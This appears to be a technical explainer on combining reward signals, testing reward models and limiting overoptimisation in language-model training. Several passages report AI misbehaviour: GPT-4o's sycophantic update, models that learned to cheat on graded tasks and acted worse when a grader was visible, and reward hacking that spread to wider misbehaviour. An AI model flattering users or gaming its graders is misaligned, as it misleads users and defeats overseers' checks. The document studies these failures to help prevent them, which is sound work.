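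Reweighting the old comparisons won't help if the policy now produces answers that appear in neither pool, such as three-page emails when judges saw only short ones. Those answers need fresh judgements over several rounds of training. In each round, the developer should pair some of the new answers with old ones to keep the scores on a common scale.

When good judges are scarce, as pharmacists might be, the developer's remaining option is to restrict the policy by raising the KL coefficient, using a pessimistic reward, or sending unfamiliar questions to a person. The policy will then miss some better answers outside the range that was judged. This loss is probably acceptable for advice about drug interactions, but probably not for a tool that suggests birthday messages.

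## Combining several reward signals in one training run

Even a reward model with good coverage measures only part of what a developer wants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the criteria behind ChatGPT's reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, and whether users like them. Scores for these criteria come from different feedback sources, but the training algorithm needs a single reward for each output, so the developer has to choose a rule for combining the scores.

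### Sums, minimums, thresholds and gates

Suppose three signals each score three answers to the ibuprofen question from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Expert preference | Predicted user rating | Drug-facts check | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and friendly | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Flattering, omits the interaction | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.3 |
| Bare list of facts | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.4 |

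The average, a *weighted sum* with equal weights, favours the flattering answer. Weighted sums, which *DVAO* (2026) describes as the usual practice, let a high score on one signal make up for a low score on another. This is fine for tone and brevity but dangerous for drug facts.

Ranking answers by their minimum score favours the cautious answer, because no other score can make up for the lowest one. This rule, like the one that protects the worst-off group, needs scores on a common scale. Otherwise, a badly calibrated signal that always scored low would determine every ranking.

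A *threshold* rule could pick the answer with the highest expert score among those scoring at least 0.95 on drug facts. Only the bare list meets that threshold, but at 0.9 the cautious answer would be chosen. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) develops a version for language models that maximises one main objective while keeping the others above adjustable levels. If such a level applies to the policy's average rather than to each answer, a policy can meet a safety level of 0.95 even though one answer in twenty scores zero.

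A *gate* turns a signal on, off or down depending on something else. In the tool-calling experiments in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026), answers received no reward for format, length or structure unless their accuracy score was positive. This kept the model from being rewarded for the format of wrong answers.

Developers can also use a different set of prompts for each signal. Han and colleagues used the Love-reaction model to score answers to live users' prompts, the safety model for adversarial prompts, and the helpfulness model for instruction and reasoning prompts. The signals still compete because all three update the same policy.

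### Nominal and effective weights

A signal's influence on a weighted sum depends on its spread as well as its weight. Suppose expert preference has a weight of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, while the predicted user rating has a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 5. After weighting, their standard deviations are 0.8 and 1.0. If the two are independent, the user rating supplies 61% of the variance in the total reward, despite having only a fifth of the total weight.

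Differences in scale between reward signals can change which answer gets the higher total reward. Suppose the experts' model has a weight of 0.8 and scores a cautious answer 1.1 points above a flattering one, while the user-rating model has a weight of 0.2 and scores the flattering answer 5 points higher. The weighted gaps are 0.88 and 1.0, so the flattering answer gets the higher total. Standardising divides each signal by its own standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 1 and 5, the weighted gaps become 0.88 and 0.2, and the cautious answer gets the higher total. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the one with the largest scale accounts for about 91% of the total variance.

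Standardising reward signals makes sense when their units are arbitrary, as they usually are for learned scores. If two signals both measured minutes of a user's time saved, standardising them would throw away useful information.

Whether the developer standardises rewards before or after adding them also matters. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and gives each output an *advantage*, which is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose a group has two outputs and there are two pass-or-fail checks. If one output passes both checks and the other passes neither, the better output gets an advantage of 1. It also gets 1 if it passes only one check, because standardising the total removes the difference between the two cases. *GDPO* (2026) proposes standardising each reward within the group before adding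 them, which gives 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out that this method still weights the rewards implicitly and that conflicting signals can still interfere with each other.

### What standardising leaves unsolved

Standardising gives every signal the same spread, but correlated signals still have extra influence on the total. For example, a reward might give equal weights to a correctness check, a thumbs-up predictor and an AI judge of warmth, all with a standard deviation of 1. If the last two have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with correctness, each has a correlation of 0.81 with the total, compared with 0.48 for correctness. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) describes the same problem in a dean's index of staff performance, where teaching and administration count for more than publications because they are correlated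 with each other.

Olaleye and colleagues measured how much the reward signals overlapped while training a small Qwen model to call tools. If the signals were standardised and summed, correlations between them would account for 34% of the sum's variance with two signals, 49% with three and 57% with four. In the two-signal case, format had half the nominal weight of accuracy, but its covariance with the total would be 87% as large as accuracy's.

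This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the sum still rewards a point of accuracy twice as much as a point of format. Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that no correction is needed if the weights are only meant to set that ratio. But a developer who added the warmth judge as a third independent opinion would have a problem, because the judge's scores mostly repeat those of the thumbs-up predictor.

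Their proposed correction, *whitening*, turns the signals into uncorrelated components before applying the weights. It can go badly wrong when signals are nearly identical. With two signals weighted a > b, the lighter one gets a negative weight once the correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²)

Whitening, which removes the correlation between reward signals before they are combined, can turn a positive weight negative. With two signals weighted 1.0 and 0.3, this happens to the smaller weight when their correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics run where the correlation was about 0.98, the weights became 2.94 and −2.01, so training penalised correct formatting, and the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. With three signals on a tool-calling task, whitening combined with another change to the standardisation raised the training reward by 3.8% compared with GDPO, but accuracy on held-out tasks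 didn't improve. Dropping one of two near-duplicate signals seems safer than whitening them.

A signal's spread also changes during training. Suppose half the outputs pass a format check at the start and 99% pass later, so the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. If the developer keeps dividing by 0.5, the signal's contribution shrinks to a fifth. If the developer recalculates the spread across all outputs, each rare failure is about 10 standard deviations below average, and a missing bracket can outweigh a wrong answer. Calculating the spread within small groups limits this effect, but the signal disappears whenever every output in a group passes.

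Rescaling the advantages across the whole batch afterwards amplifies whatever variation is left. *GDPO* includes this step, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) works out its effect for a single reward. If only a quarter of the groups still contain any variation, the advantages in those groups double.

Standardising a noisy signal also amplifies its noise. If a reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the true quality of a group of answers has a standard deviation of only 0.1, then 90% of the variance is noise, and standardising still scales the signal up to a standard deviation of 1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division by the standard deviation improved results with noisy, finely graded rewards. The change made little difference on mathematics, where an exact check gave 0 or 1.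 A developer who combines both kinds of signal may therefore need to scale them differently. The developer should also log each signal's spread and its correlation with the total throughout the run.

### Why optimisation finds the weakest signal

Adding a weak signal to a strong one can make the reward worse. Suppose an expert signal and a user signal each equal true quality plus an independent error. The variance is 1 for true quality, 0.25 for the expert signal's error, and 4 for the user signal's error, and all three follow bell-shaped distributions.

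An output that scores one standard deviation above average on the expert signal alone is, on average, 0.89 points better in true quality. If the developer averages the expert and user signals equally, the figure drops to 0.70, because best-of-N often selects outputs that the user signal overrates. The ideal weights, 16 to 1 in favour of the expert signal, raise it only from 0.89 to 0.90, so adding the weaker user signal can do much more harm than good.

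This calculation treats the errors as random, but the policy can also learn to produce them. Suppose the policy can gain at most 1 more point on the expert signal by improving its answers, while flattery can raise the predicted user rating by 6. With weights of 0.8 on the expert signal and 0.2 on the user rating, the improvement adds 0.8 to the combined reward and the flattery adds 1.2. With a KL penalty, training favours whichever change adds more reward per nat of divergence, and a few stock phrases usually add little divergence. A small weight reduces the reward for each point gained through flattery but doesn't limit how many points the policy can gain. Capping the gain from user ratings at 2 points would limit the reward from flattery to 0.4.

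### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and completed the rollout the next day. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

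The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But their hands-on testing didn't explicitly look for sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

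OpenAI's account is firmer about what happened than about why:

| Stated as fact | Offered as an early assessment or belief |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data | The changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check |
| Offline and A/B results looked favourable, and some testers had doubts | Each of the changes may have contributed |
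| No launch test tracked sycophancy | User feedback probably amplified the shift |
| OpenAI withdrew the update | Memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though there is no evidence that it does so broadly |

OpenAI was more definite in a shorter post from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post gives the weights of the signals or the results of retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The thumbs signal plausibly contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI has not shown how much.

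A primary reward signal can lose influence even if its weight stays the same. When it is the only signal, its correlation with the total reward is 1. Adding an independent signal with half its standard deviation lowers the correlation to 0.89, and adding one with the same standard deviation instead lowers it to 0.71.

Meta's experiment provides more direct evidence for the mechanism, because its versions differed only in the weight on Love reactions. Han and colleagues kept helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and set the Love weight to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. A weight of 0.1 raised Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 produced the 28% rise described earlier. Helpfulness scores fell further as the Love weight rose, while safety scores fell by similar amounts at both nonzero weights. The Love model also sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users rarely react warmly to being refused.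 Filtering its training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

The GPT-4o A/B test was a weak safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are better. At least one important measure therefore needs to stay out of the reward. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good.

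### Learning when to trust each signal

Fixed weights give a signal the same importance on every prompt, even where it is unreliable. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, a paper at the language-processing conference ACL 2026, describe a reward model that can reduce a signal's influence when it is uncertain. (It has no connection with the PRISM dataset described earlier.) The model has eight small scoring heads on top of one frozen language model. Like the simpler distributional model described earlier, each head gives an answer a mean score μ and a spread s. The probability that it assigns to A beating B is approximately

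σ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(1 + (π/8)(s(A)² + s(B)²)))

If a head scores A two points above B, it predicts an 87% chance that A wins when both spreads are 0.3, but only 67% when both are 3. A larger spread also reduces how much each comparison changes the head's mean scores during training. The heads start to specialise without being assigned specialties, with some doing better on humour and others on facts. A second stage freezes the heads and trains a router that weights them according to the prompt.

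PRISM picked the preferred answer 79.1% of the time on HelpSteer2, compared with 76.3% for a single Bradley–Terry score and 78.3% for MiCRo, the strongest alternative tested. Its average spread was 25% higher on an unfamiliar benchmark, so the model seems less certain outside its training data.

Zhou and colleagues then trained three policies on each version of the reward. With the single score, the policies' win rates rose early and then collapsed, while the full PRISM reward remained stable. They also tested the policies on Arena-Hard v2.0, which uses different prompts:

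| Reward used in training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.2 | 2.55 | 12.7 |
| Single Bradley–Terry score | 2.3 | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| PRISM, routed mean scores only | 3.05 | 6.15 | 19.2 |
| PRISM, full distribution | 3.75 | 6.55 | 20.2 |

The full version did best for all three policies. Zhou and colleagues credit its use of uncertainty, but capping the reward could by itself have prevented some reward hacking. The full version rewards an answer with its probability of beating a baseline answer, which can't exceed 1, while the version with mean scores has no cap.

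In *ENCORE* (AAAI-26), Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a simpler way to weight safety rules. They had Llama3-70B grade about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten rules, such as avoiding discrimination. They calculated the *entropy* of each rule's grades, which is low when most answers get the same grade and high when the grades are evenly spread. Rules with higher entropy tended to be worse at identifying the answer people preferred, with correlations between entropy and accuracy of −0.84 and −0.96 on two safety datasets.

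ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to exp(−H/2), where H is the rule's entropy. Two rules with entropies of 1 and 2 would get 62% and 38% of the weight. On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer, this weighting reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a trained weighting network. Nearly all of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five categories, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

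A rule can have low entropy without being useful. One that gives every answer the same grade has zero entropy and would get the largest weight, although it can't separate any two answers. A developer with some trusted labels should check each rule's accuracy directly. Li and colleagues tested only the reward model's accuracy, so their results don't show whether a policy trained with these weights would be harder to mislead.

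*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) presents SMORM, a method for training one model on two kinds of feedback. SMORM puts two heads on a shared language model. One learns from pairwise preferences, and the other predicts ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. The training loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus the squared error of the predicted ratings, and both terms update the shared model.

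The researchers tested SMORM outside its training distribution by training reward models on one preference dataset and optimising policies on prompts from another. A larger gold reward model judged the results. With Gemma 2B, averaging the scores of separately trained preference and attribute models helped in reinforcement learning, but did worse than an ordinary preference model in best-of-N selection. The researchers blame the weaker attribute model, which is the problem the noise calculation predicts.

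SMORM did best in both tests. Using only its preference head worked about as well as averaging the two heads, so the benefit seems to come from what the shared model learns. The attribute ratings can improve training without adding a weak score to the final reward. Joint training also helped the attribute head, whose RewardBench score rose from 66.0 to 79.9 with Mistral-7B and the smaller training set.

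The theory behind SMORM assumes that attribute ratings and preferences broadly agree. This assumption is reasonable for correctness, but less so for a safety attribute that often conflicts with what users like. The gold model was also a learned reward model, trained on the dataset that supplied the test prompts. When Mistral-7B replaced Gemma, the ordinary reward model showed no clear reward hacking in the out-of-distribution test, though SMORM still scored higher.

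### When one of the signals is a faulty check

An automatic check has no random rater error, but it can reliably reward the wrong thing. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how this affects a model. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, including some that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat on other graded tasks too, but it behaved no worse than the regular model when the situation did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to misbehave in such cases by adding a prompt that said it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

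This limit may not apply to every model. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent experiment in which learning to hack rewards did lead to wider misbehaviour. The two studies used different models and training tasks, so they don't show how far the behaviour would spread in another system. Both suggest that testing a model only in ordinary conversation could miss what it learned from a faulty check.

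Adding a second reward may not cancel out a faulty one. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first trained a small open model to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still learned to cheat, and mixing in more constitution training during this stage didn't reduce the cheating. The constitution training used separate prompts, so it probably never penalised the model on the tasks where cheating was rewarded.

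Lowering a faulty check's weight reduces the reward for cheating, but as with flattery, the policy will still cheat if doing so is easy enough. Fixing the check or removing it from training is better. In *Shallow Beliefs*, training on tasks that were harder to exploit reduced the wider misbehaviour.

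## Testing a reward model before training on it

A developer can find many of these faults before training, when they are still easy to fix. The basic test is accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the judge preferred. Accuracy over the whole dataset can be high even when the model fails badly on part of it, so the developer should calculate accuracy separately for each feedback source, each group of raters and each logging policy.

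### How 80% accuracy can hide a coin toss

Suppose three quarters of the comparisons come from contractors judging general questions, and one quarter from pharmacists judging questions about medicines. The reward model agrees with the contractors 90% of the time and with the pharmacists 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%.

On general questions, training teaches the policy to write what the contractors like, with some mistakes. On questions about medicines, the scores don't indicate which answer is better, but they still differ, and training pushes the policy towards whatever raises them. If the reward model favours short, friendly answers here too, as the contractors did, the policy will learn to give short, friendly advice about drug interactions and leave out the warnings. It would be safer to give every answer about medicines the same score, because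 the policy would then learn nothing from them.

The 80% also depends on the mix of questions. If half of the product's users ask about medicines, the figure for them is 70%.

A random test set of 400 pairs would contain only about 100 from the pharmacists, and the 95% interval around the reward model's 50% accuracy on those pairs would run from 40% to 60%, so it makes sense to test equal numbers from each source. The developer should also have a second pharmacist judge some of the pairs, because no reward model can predict random votes. If each pharmacist independently picks the better answer 75% of the time, two of them will agree on about 63% of pairs, and a perfect reward model would match a single vote 75% of the time. Agreement of 63% between pharmacists would suggest that the reward model is at fault for its 50% accuracy.

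Overall accuracy can also hide a reward model's poor performance for one group of raters. Suppose 70 raters like short answers, 30 like long ones, and the two groups disagree on half of the pairs. A reward model that has learned the majority's preferences is 100% accurate for the 70, 50% for the 30 and 85% overall.

For logging policies, it helps to separate pairs in which one policy wrote both answers from pairs that compare two policies. A reward model might score 95% on pairs with one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, by recognising the strong model's style, but 60% on pairs in which one model wrote both answers. The 60% is the better guide to training, where every output comes from the policy being trained.

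Reward models can also favour answers from language models related to them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models built from different language models ranked eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Each type of reward model ranked answers from its own base model, or that model's close relatives, slightly higher than the other types did.

### Accuracy on one person's preferences

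*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model can predict what one user wants, which a breakdown by group doesn't show. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that followed the list and one written to avoid it. Human raters gave the answers that followed the list about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the others about 1.5, while both kinds scored above 4.2 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness.

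The best reward model, again Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right answer 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject. When the researchers gave it the user's list, its accuracy rose to 98–99%, so the pairs are not too ambiguous to judge.

However, the 76% does not really measure personalisation, because the reward models in the main test saw no information about the user and could beat chance only where the user's wishes matched what most people like. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general, by 0.3 to 0.7 points on the raters' scale. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt generally lowered accuracy. Using a second model to turn those questions into a list of likely wishes recovered the loss and often brought a small gain. A developer who wants a personalised reward should therefore check that it does better with the right user's history than with no history or another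 user's.

### Calibration

A reward model can rank answers well and still exaggerate the differences between them. Because the Bradley–Terry formula turns each score gap into a probability, the developer can check whether answers that should win 75% of the time actually do. To compute the *expected calibration error*, the developer sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted and actual win rates, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. Suppose the model predicts 75% for 600 pairs and is right on 74%, and predicts 95% for another 400 and is right on 70%. The error is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 25, or 10.6 percentage points.

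Tripling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but makes training push the policy harder toward high-scoring answers. The gap of 1.1 between the two ibuprofen answers becomes 3.3, and the predicted preference rises from 75% to 96%. With a KL coefficient of 1, the policy then gives the cautious answer 90% of the time, instead of 50% with the original scores. Dividing all the scores by a constant corrects uniform exaggeration, but it can't fix a model that is well calibrated for the contractors and overconfident about medicines, so calibration also needs a separate check for each source.

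*RewardBench 2* includes a related test for questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose red scores 3, violet 1 and brown 0.5. Both right answers rank above the wrong one, but training on these scores would favour red over violet more strongly than violet over brown.

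### Outputs from the target policy

The tests so far use logged answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the training prompts or the policy's outputs differ substantially from those in the benchmark. The direct check is to sample two answers per prompt from the policy about to be trained, have trusted judges compare them, and calculate the reward model's accuracy on those pairs.

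Training will move the policy towards high-scoring answers, which are rare in an ordinary sample. Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers to each prompt, can preview them with little compute. With N = 16, the distribution of winners has a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats from the starting policy. Judges can compare each winner with a randomly chosen answer to the same prompt, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the winner only half the time, the reward model's highest scores don't identify better answers, even if the model is accurate on ordinary pairs.

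### Length, style and flattery

Held-out data can't expose a shortcut that also works in the held-out data. If the longer answer was usually better in both the training and the test sets, a reward model that merely counts words will do well on both. To find such shortcuts, the developer can change one feature of an answer and keep its content fixed:

- Repeat a point that the answer has already made.
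- Turn the paragraphs into bullet points.
- Open with "What a thoughtful question!"
- Replace a correction of the user's mistake with agreement.

The first three edits shouldn't raise the score, and the last should lower it. The size of the change matters more than its direction. If the compliment adds 0.4 points and a correct answer about a drug typically scores 1.1 points higher than an incorrect one, a few compliments could raise the score as much as correcting the answer would.

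Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used edits of this kind to test reward models trained on safety data. They had a language model pad the answers, put harmful words in capitals, repeat harmful phrases or misspell harmful words, and then measured how far the reward model's accuracy dropped. A misspelt instruction for making a weapon is as dangerous as a correctly spelt one, so the misspelling shouldn't raise its score.

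Another check is to see how well style alone predicts the judges' choices. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their benchmark, using only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of", or only measures such as length and punctuation. The best classifier reached 65% accuracy. That is well above chance and higher than several reward models scored on the same subject, though the classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark itself. Ma and colleagues nevertheless take the result as evidence that style can't reliably separate the answers. A developer can train a similar classifier on the company's own comparisons. If it reaches 65%, a reward model's 68% accuracy is very little evidence that the model judges more than style.

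### Searching for wrongly scored outputs

A developer can only write edits for weaknesses someone has thought of. Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, uses the reward model itself to look for other weaknesses, namely good answers that score too low and bad answers that score too high.

To find a good answer that the reward model underrates, REFORM starts with a policy trained to give answers that people prefer. At each step, it takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks one that gives the partial answer a low reward, with an extra term intended to keep the text fluent. These are all tokens the policy might write, so the finished answer should still be good. For example, it might be a refusal to help with a burglary, worded so unusually that the reward model scores it below instructions for committing one. To find a bad answer that the reward model overrates, REFORM uses a policy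 trained on flipped preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward.

The repair then takes three steps:

1. Run the search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits most confidently, because earlier work suggested that these have the most influence on what it learns.
2. Keep a new good answer only if it scores below the original bad one, and a new bad answer only if it scores above the original good one.
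3. Add these pairs to the training data with the correct labels, and train the reward model again.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two safety datasets, Anthropic-HH and BeaverTails. Methods that used random edits or edits suggested by a language model could also find overrated bad answers, but they mostly failed to find underrated good ones. REFORM did better at finding those. On average, the repaired reward models lost less accuracy under the four kinds of edit than ordinary ones, and the researchers report no loss of quality on unedited answers.

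REFORM's weak point is that it assumes an answer is good because a good policy wrote it. Steering that policy towards low scores could produce a bad answer, and adding it to the training data labelled as good would damage the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang had GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 check whether the answers they found were still of the intended kind, and suggest that developers could have people judge them before retraining. Human review seems worthwhile, particularly for medical questions, where a fluent answer may contain an error that neither model notices.

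### What a benchmark score predicts

Developers often download a reward model chosen by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* is one of the more careful benchmarks. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, which reduces the risk that a reward model was trained on them. Except in the last area, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score about 25%.

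The researchers checked answers differently depending on the area. Two language models had to agree on whether an answer was factual, a program tested whether it followed an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u", and the researchers verified every mathematics item by hand. The final score is the unweighted average of the six areas, which can hide a weakness just as the 80% did. The top model in the paper averaged 84.1 but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions.

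Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models perform in best-of-N selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with instruction training but no preference training, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the test results of their selected answers. This is strong evidence, but the reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The researchers also chose a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger models' answers were too often all correct.

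They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu models, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu, weak on the benchmark | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
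| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points, to 54.5. One that scored 49.8 raised it to 60.2. Without the three weak models, the correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results is about −0.7 across the other 14, because the models built from Llama Instruct have the highest benchmark scores and the worst PPO results. The benchmark identified the very bad reward models, but among the nine that matched the policy, a higher benchmark score brought no further gain.

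Tulu and Llama Instruct start from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training, so they are more closely related than Malik and colleagues suggest by describing the Llama-based models as coming from a different lineage. The paper also groups the two reward models trained on other prompts with those that did well in best-of-N, although at 49.2 and 50.0 they did worse than most of the matching ones.

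The experiment used only five mismatched reward models and one policy, so it can't show why the mismatch matters or how general the effect is. Each PPO result is also the best checkpoint of its run, so the figures would not show whether a policy improved and then collapsed. Even so, the gap is large, and it persisted for the Llama-based models when the researchers changed the KL coefficient. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to a model related to their own policy, which seems sensible given how little the top scorer achieved.

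*Personalized RewardBench* claims much more than its evidence supports. It calls accuracy on the benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy, but it compared only six reward models. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, and with six models neither is distinguishable from chance. The least accurate of the six came second in both tests.

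### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues offer one explanation for why accuracy doesn't determine training success. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of training depends on how far apart the scores are for the answers the policy gives. They measure this spread with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the policy's answers to a prompt.

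Suppose a policy gives answer A 25% of the time, answer B 75% of the time and answer C almost never. A is the best answer and C is the worst.

| Reward model | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.000075 |
| Less accurate | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.75 |

The less accurate model wrongly scores C above B, but this hardly matters while the policy almost never gives C. The accurate model uses nearly all of its range to separate C from A and B, which leaves A and B only 0.02 points apart. The less accurate model scores them 2 points apart, so it initially pushes the policy towards A 100 times as strongly.

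Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the minimum time tenfold. They also prove that, for a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, training on a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training on one that misranks almost every pair of answers. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy reward sometimes worked better than training on the true reward because the proxy had higher variance.

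Dividing the scores by their spread over a broad dataset wouldn't help the accurate model in the table, since most of that spread comes from answers like C. Dividing by the spread within each group of the policy's outputs would enlarge the gap between A and B, but it would also enlarge any noise in that gap. A developer can measure reward variance before training, without collecting any judgements, by scoring several of the policy's answers to each prompt. A reward model that strongly prefers flattery also has a high variance, so a high value doesn't prove that the model is good.

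Better prediction may also not help when less accurate reward models already produce policies about as good as those trained on the true reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five methods of learning a reward for simulated robots from 60 comparisons. Each method could choose the most informative pairs to ask about. The methods clearly differed in how well they predicted held-out preferences, but policies trained on the resulting rewards performed similarly across 12 control tasks, equal to or slightly below policies trained on the true reward.

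The rewards may all have been good enough, as with the nine matching models in Malik and colleagues' experiment. But the training method learned from fixed recordings, and Zhou and Biyik note that such methods largely ignore the reward when the recordings contain only expert behaviour, so they also trained policies with every reward set to zero. A developer can run the same control. If a policy trained on zeros does as well as one trained with the reward model, the developer can't use the experiment to tell a good reward from a bad one.

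The reward models were also tiny by language-model standards, and a single simulated judge supplied the preferences. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd of real people, none of the five methods predicted them well, and choosing the pairs strategically worked no better than choosing them at random.

### What a pass allows

A reward model that passes all these tests can reasonably be used for best-of-N selection on similar prompts, or for a short training run that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The result applies only to the policy and judges used in the tests. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can work well for one policy but train another slowly, so a developer who changes the base model needs to repeat at least the tests on the policy's own outputs.

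Passing a test isn't enough to justify a long training run, because the reward model will score far more outputs in training than in any test. Suppose one output in 10,000 exploits an error in the reward. A test of 300 outputs has a 97% chance of including no such output. A training run that samples 800,000 outputs will produce about 80, and each high score makes similar outputs more likely. Judges therefore need to keep checking the highest-scoring outputs during the run.

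## Deciding how far to optimise a learned reward

Even a good reward model supports only a limited amount of optimisation. Stopping training too early misses possible improvements, while continuing too long causes overoptimisation. A developer can estimate the best stopping point before a run, but needs human judgements during the run to confirm it.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Researchers had often noticed overoptimisation before 2022, but measuring it with human judgements was too expensive. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement using the gold reward model described earlier. This 6-billion-parameter model labelled the comparisons used to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team then recorded how the gold score changed as best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning raised the proxy score.

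They describe the results in terms of d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy in nats:

- Best-of-N: gain in gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

On a best-of-N curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of about 6 samples gives a gain of 0.75 at 1 nat. The gain peaks at 1.0 when d = α/(2β) = 2, which is 4 nats or about 147 samples. At 9 nats, or about 22,000 samples, the gain is back down to 0.75, so the developer is generating thousands of times more text for the same quality that 6 samples gave.

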